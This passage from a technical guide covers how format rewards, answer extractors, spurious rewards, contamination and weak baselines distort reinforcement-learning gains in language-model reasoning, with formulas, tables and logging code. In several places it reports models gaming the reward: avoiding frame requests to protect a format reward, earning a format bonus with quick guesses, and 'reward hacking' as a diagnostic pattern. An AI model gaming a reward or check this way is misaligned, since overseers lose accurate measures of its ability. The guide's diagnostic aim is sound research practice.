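The size of the penalty alone can't explain why some models succeeded and others failed. *Logic-RL* penalized a broken format about as heavily, relative to its other reward levels, as the reward Zeng and colleagues tested. Its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still learned to solve the puzzles, but from the start it could usually produce its answer tags within the token limit and get some puzzles right. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, started with low accuracy on mathematics and followed the format poorly. Qwen2.5-7B's later decline under the penalty is harder to explain, because that model resembles the Logic-RL model in most respects.

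Some tasks need a strict rule because the structure serves a function. In *Ring-Zero*, the stricter rule ended runaway text after the answer. He et al. give their claim-checking model a format reward of 1 only if every action is inside its prescribed tags and the model adds no information tags. If information tags mark retrieved evidence, as their name suggests, the second condition stops the model from inventing its sources.

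Even when a model takes actions, a separate format reward may be unnecessary. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the correctness reward, the model learned to avoid these requests, because a malformed one would lose the format reward, while a random guess didn't risk it. The team dropped the format reward, since a malformed request already ends the attempt and prevents the model from earning the correctness reward.

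Strict instructions can also conflict with the verifier. Yang and colleagues ask for all fractions in LaTeX, but their verifier accepts only matching text or numbers that it can convert to decimals. If the reference is 0.5, the answer `\frac{1}{2}` follows the instruction but fails both tests.

### Choosing a remedy from the initial parse rate

Before training, sample a few hundred rollouts from the starting model with the real prompt, temperature and length limit. If many of them hit the limit, raise it first. Then run a strict and a lenient extractor on the same outputs:

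```python
parse_rate = sum(strict(o) is not None for o, ref in samples) / len(samples)
solved = [o for o, ref in samples if matches(lenient(o), ref)]
rejected = [o for o in solved if strict(o) is None]
lost = len(rejected) / len(solved) if solved else None
```

`lost` is the share of apparently correct solutions that the strict rule would reject. A lenient extractor can pick up the right number by accident, so it helps to read some of these solutions. The thresholds below come from the earlier table of group sizes, not from a training experiment.

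| What the sample shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Parse rate above about 50%, some correct answers | strict extractor and correctness reward alone |
| Parse rate of 5% to 50% | better prompt, then larger groups |
| Below 5%, but the lenient extractor finds correct answers reliably | better prompt, then the lenient extractor with a small bonus for format |
| Below 5%, and the lenient extractor is unreliable | better prompt, then brief fine-tuning |
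| High parse rate, almost no correct answers | easier problems |

A better prompt is the first fix to try because it requires no training and leaves the reward unchanged. In preliminary experiments for *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), ending the prompt with an opening think tag made models follow the format more often, and adding one worked example stabilized training on one dataset. Worked examples lowered accuracy in the Qwen2.5-Math results, however, so it helps to check accuracy as well as the parse rate after each change.

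If the prompt alone doesn't get the model to box its answers, a lenient extractor can still reward correct reasoning when the box is missing, and a small bonus can teach the model to use it. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), for example, adds 0.1 to its accuracy reward when the answer is boxed. In the first table of this section, a bonus of that size left every correct solution with a positive advantage. Wrong answers can earn the bonus too, so it may still reward quick guesses in groups without a correct answer. Once most outputs have the box, the team can remove the bonus and switch to the strict extractor.

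Fine-tuning should be as short as possible. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data for different numbers of steps, with 512 examples per step, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. Average accuracy was 49.6% without fine-tuning, 48.2% after 10 steps, 44.6% after 20 and 34.0% after 4,000. The experiment used only one model, and the data were not chosen to teach a format, but even 20 steps lowered accuracy by 5 points. A team could instead fine-tune on the starting model's own correct solutions with the missing box added, which would change the reasoning less, though these experiments didn't test that. The team can decide when to stop by checking the parse rate every few steps.

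## Measuring whether reasoning or only format improved

When measured accuracy rises during training, the model may be solving more problems, or it may only have learned to put its answers where the extractor looks. The simplest way to separate the two is to split accuracy into the parse rate and the accuracy among parsed outputs:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{parsed}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{parsed})$$

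Suppose the extractor can parse 60% of outputs before training, and 75% of those are correct. Measured accuracy is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%. After training it can parse 96%, and again 75% of those are correct, so measured accuracy is 0.96 × 0.75 = 72%. The entire 27-point gain comes from the higher parse rate.

Usually both factors change. If p is the parse rate and a is the accuracy among parsed outputs, the gain divides exactly into two parts:

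$$\Delta(pa) = \bar{a}\,\Delta p + \bar{p}\,\Delta a$$

The bars mark the average of the values before and after training. The first part is the gain from readability, and the second is the gain from better answers among the readable outputs.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* compares versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 after 100 training steps. The last column below divides the reported answer accuracy by the reported format accuracy.

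| Training | Correct format | Correct answer | Correct among well-formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| GRPO, format reward only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted outputs | 95.0% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

By this split, readability accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.4 points gained with the format reward, but only 5.7 of the 12.3 points gained with the correctness reward. The split assumes that every correct answer also passed the format check. That can't be quite true, because the check rejects `\boxed{(0,1)}`, and some problems have an interval or a point as their answer.

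### Answers that the extractor did not read

The second factor is measured on a different set of outputs before and after training. In the first example, that set contains 60% of the outputs at the start and 96% at the end. If the outputs that became readable come from harder problems, reasoning improved even though the factor stayed at 75%.

The table shows three versions of that example with 1,000 problems. In each, the strict extractor finds 450 correct answers before training and 720 after. It leaves 400 outputs unread before training and 40 after. The versions differ in how many of the 400 contain a correct answer. In all three, 30 of the 40 contain one.

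| Correct answers among the 400 unread outputs | True accuracy before | True accuracy after | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 75% | +20 points |
| 300 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 380 | 83% | 75% | −8 points |

The split is the same in all three versions, so it can't tell a large improvement from a decline. Only the unread outputs can.

A person can grade a random sample of the outputs that the answer extractor could not read. If there are 400 of these among 1,000 outputs, and the person grades 100 and finds half correct, the standard error of that share is about 5 points. This adds only about 2 points of error to overall accuracy, because the unread outputs are 40% of the total. The grader should not know which model wrote each output.

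A lenient extractor can also separate gains in reasoning from gains in format, using every output. It has to apply the same rules to both models and count an output without an answer as wrong. If it skipped such outputs, a model could appear to improve by leaving hard problems unanswered.

### Scoring stored outputs twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) applied this method to released models. The lenient extractor accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", after "option" or "choice", or on a line of its own. The format gain is the gain measured with the original extractor minus the gain measured with the lenient one.

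Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy on 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers. With the lenient extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points were format gain. For example, the untrained model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the B in a box.

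Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of base and trained models with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the original extractors and 4.0 with the lenient one, so 82% of the original gain came from format. When language models, rather than extractors, read a sample of the responses, the share was 77%.

These figures do not apply in every setting. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all the answers that the lenient extractor could read, and box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with *DAPO*, the format share was about 2%, though with a wide margin of error. The 82% is also not an estimate for the scores published by Zeng and colleagues, who released most of the trained models, because the prompts were Lyu's own and their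 script can read letters outside boxes.

A lenient extractor also makes mistakes. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, a third extractor showed a gain of only 1.0 point because it recognized answers that Lyu's lenient extractor had missed, mostly options written out in full. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers away from the places Lyu's extractor checks, and the score under that extractor fell by 19 points. Comparing how often the extractor finds an answer for each model can help detect this problem. In the main comparisons, it found one in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models'.

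### Training on format alone

Another approach is to train a model with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct and measure how much the model improves. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* did this with GRPO and eight rollouts per problem. The reward was 1 if the output had a box containing valid mathematics and 0 otherwise. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the tests were MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

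The model kept pace with correctness training for about 15 steps and then levelled off. The paper associates this early phase with about 85% of the improvement, but it describes the 85% in one place as a share of the whole gain and in another as a share of the gain in the early phase. The final scores, averaged over the three tests, allow the share of the whole gain to be calculated directly for six models.

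| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of the gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
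| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

Small differences in this table mean little. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and counts for a third of the average, so one more correct answer there adds 1.1 points. The gap between 91% for a Qwen model and 44% for Mathstral, a version of Mistral, is less likely to be noise. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 1% of MATH-500 before training. A model built for mathematics can probably do better than that, so much of its gain likely came from producing answers the grader could read.

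Before either kind of training, the Qwen model could already solve 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts. The figure was the same after format training and only slightly higher, 94.4%, after correctness training. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning brought out existing ability. On AIME 2024, however, correctness training raised the figure from 63.3% to 73.3%. That is a difference of only three problems, but it may reflect some new ability on harder questions.

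### Spurious Rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a format reward alongside several more unusual ones. The format reward gave 1 to any response with a non-empty box, even if the answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gain after 300 steps of GRPO with each reward.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
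|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | +21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | +13.8 |

The format reward produced nearly half of the gain from rewarding correct answers, but less than the random reward did. Learning to box answers therefore can't be the only reason that random rewards helped. One difference is that a format reward has no effect once every rollout has a box, while a random reward keeps giving different rewards to rollouts in the same group.

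The results depended heavily on the model family.

| Model family | Result of rewards unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | large gains, +13.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model with the format reward |
| Qwen2.5 (general) | clear gains, except with random rewards |
| OLMo2 | roughly flat, with significant gains only from correct answers |
| Llama 3 | usually little gain, sometimes a decline |

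This comparison is uneven for the format reward because only the Qwen2.5-Math models received a system prompt that asks for a box. An OLMo or Llama model had to discover the box by chance. In the format-only experiment described above, where every model was asked for a box, a Llama model with extra mathematics training gained nearly 12 points.

Shao and colleagues also looked for changes in how the model reasoned. Before training, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 included Python code, which was never executed. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. After training with any of the rewards unrelated to correctness, about 90% or more of responses contained code.

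More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If responses with and without code had each kept the same accuracy, a rise in code use from 65% to 90% of responses would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. A rise to 100% would have added 11.5 points. With random rewards the gain was 21.4 points, so at least one kind of response must also have become more accurate or easier to extract answers from.

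### Competing explanations for the gains

In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which stops GRPO from moving a token's probability further once it is too far from its old value. Without clipping, random increases and decreases should cancel out. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping blocks only decreases. The net effect favours whatever the model already tends to write, such as code.

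Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems.

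They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is strong evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memorisation fully explains the MATH-500 results, because the new problems also differ in kind from competition problems.

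The experiment did not include a format reward, and contamination explains the gains from that reward less well. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* also tested its models on AIME 2025, MinervaMath and LiveMathBench, where Wu and colleagues had found little sign of memorisation. Training with the format reward alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for correctness training. A model can gain from learning the format whether or not it has memorised the test. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, since the trained model's score was close to the untrained model's score without the template.

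The contamination argument has two main replies. Chen et al., in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but that predictability alone does not improve accuracy. They offer a mathematical model in which random rewards can help even without contamination. They also say that their training data does not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address Wu and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the test problems. The second reply, summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that strong models of other families also gain from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

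*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that format-only and random rewards make the model switch to retrieving stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), by contrast, trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens and found that the result depended on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. Random strings have no stored answers to retrieve, so the instruction itself must have affected what the model learned.

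Under each explanation, a gain on an old benchmark with one Qwen model is weak evidence that a format reward improved reasoning. Testing the model on problems published after its release avoids those it may have memorised, and testing another model family shows whether the result depends on Qwen's pretraining.

### Gains measured from a weak baseline

A trained model can also seem to improve because the evaluation underestimates its starting model. The essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting-model scores reported in seven reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results. Most of the reported scores were much lower, and in several cases the trained model scored below the official or standardised result for its starting model. The likely causes included answer format, parsing, sampling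 temperature, the token limit and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was about 49%, while a standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. If they were measured from the higher score, the gains would shrink as follows.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
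| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any non-empty box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

By this comparison, format training raised scores no more than a better evaluation setup would have, but the last column compares scores from two different setups. In the essay's discussion on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that a better setup might also raise the trained models' scores by the same 15 points. The essay's authors agreed that ideally someone would test all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter came away thinking that the papers provided too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were false.

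A change of evaluation setup can lower one model's score much more than another's. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* evaluated the trained models SimpleRL-Zero-7B and Oat-Zero-7B with a limit of about 3,000 tokens. SimpleRL-Zero-7B averaged 53.3%, compared with a published 63.4%, and Oat-Zero-7B averaged 60.0%, compared with a published 62.0%. Using the same correction for both models would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

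The starting score varies even within that paper. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 50.8% on MATH-500 when it always picks the most probable token and 61.7% when it samples at a temperature of 0.6. Correctness training therefore appears to add more than 20 points when measured from the first score and 12.3 when measured from the second. The prompt can matter as much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, which is close to the gain from training with random rewards.

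### Verma's repaired evaluation

Verma reports that fixing an evaluation removed an apparent failure and most of the apparent effect of training. He had trained a Qwen3 model by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student model on the student's own outputs. On GSM8K, the trained model at first looked broken.

| | First evaluation | Repaired evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | on | off |
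| Token limit | 512 | 2,048 |
| Extraction | fallback to a number in the text | boxed answers only |
| Trained model | misleadingly low | 90.5% |
| Base model | no comparable score | 89.5% |

The low score came from the truncation and unreliable fallback described earlier. The repair changed three things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Running the base model through the same script mattered just as much as the repair. Without the base model's score of 89.5% for comparison, a rise from a very low score to 90.5% would have looked like a large success for the training.

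The remaining difference of one point is two questions out of 200. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so Verma is right to treat the difference as noise. Even with all 1,319 test questions, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 points if the two scores were independent. Comparing the models question by question is more sensitive because it excludes the many questions both answer correctly.

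### What to log during training

Most of these problems are easier to catch during a run than to diagnose from a final score. They can't be seen in the total reward, so the training code should log each component of the reward. For each rollout, the function below stores the extracted answer, the separate scores and whether the rollout stopped before the token limit.

```python
def summarize(groups):
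    rollouts = [r for g in groups for r in g]
    parsed = [r for r in rollouts if r.answer is not None]
    n = len(rollouts)
    return {
        "correct": sum(r.correct for r in rollouts) / n,
        "format": sum(r.format for r in rollouts) / n,
        "parsed": len(parsed) / n,
        "correct_if_parsed": sum(r.correct for r in parsed) / max(len(parsed), 1),
        "truncated": sum(not r.stopped for r in rollouts) / n,
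        "equal_groups": sum(len({r.total for r in g}) == 1 for g in groups) / len(groups),
        "all_wrong": sum(not any(r.correct for r in g) for g in groups) / len(groups),
    }
```

The function counts all-wrong groups separately because, with a format tier, `equal_groups` can fall while the model still finds no correct answers. If the run uses dynamic sampling, the function should receive the groups before the filter removes any.

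An average reward can hide learning that happens in only some batches. In one of Verma's runs on competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model had a reward of 0 on about 70% of steps because every rollout was wrong. He was about to stop the run when he noticed that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48, which showed that the model was learning, but only from a minority of its batches.

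The logs can't show why an output failed, so someone has to read samples at regular intervals. A random sample late in training will contain few failures, so it is more useful to draw a few outputs from each class: marked correct, parsed but wrong, unparsed, and truncated. Outputs marked correct are included because the verifier's statistics count any wrong answers it accepts as correct.

The final comparison should use one script to run the base and trained models on the same new questions, with the same prompt, temperature, token limit, extractor and library versions. A second comparison can give each model the prompt that suits it best, to test whether a better prompt alone would have achieved the same gain. Saving the raw outputs lets anyone score them again with another extractor. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor beside each result and reporting how often it found an answer in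 the base model's outputs.

The table lists common patterns in these measurements. "Lenient accuracy" is accuracy with a second extractor on held-out questions.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate rises, lenient accuracy stays flat | the model learned the format | the base model with a better prompt |
| Parse rate is steady, both accuracies rise | more correct answers | new problems, in case the model memorised the test |
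| Strict accuracy falls, lenient accuracy rises | answers moved away from where the extractor looks | unread outputs |
| Reward is 0 and most rollouts are truncated | the token limit is too low | a higher limit |
| Reward is 0, rollouts finish, parse rate is near 0 | the extractor or the prompt is at fault | the extractor's result beside each output |
| Format reward is near 1, correctness stays near 0 | guessing, or problems that are too hard | response length and easier problems |
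| Most groups have equal scores and are all wrong | no signal about correctness | easier problems or larger groups |
| Most groups have equal scores and are all correct | the model has mastered these problems | harder problems, or stop |
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | reward hacking or a verifier error | each reward term, and accepted answers by hand |
| Accuracy rises on old tests but not on new ones | memorised test problems | another model family |
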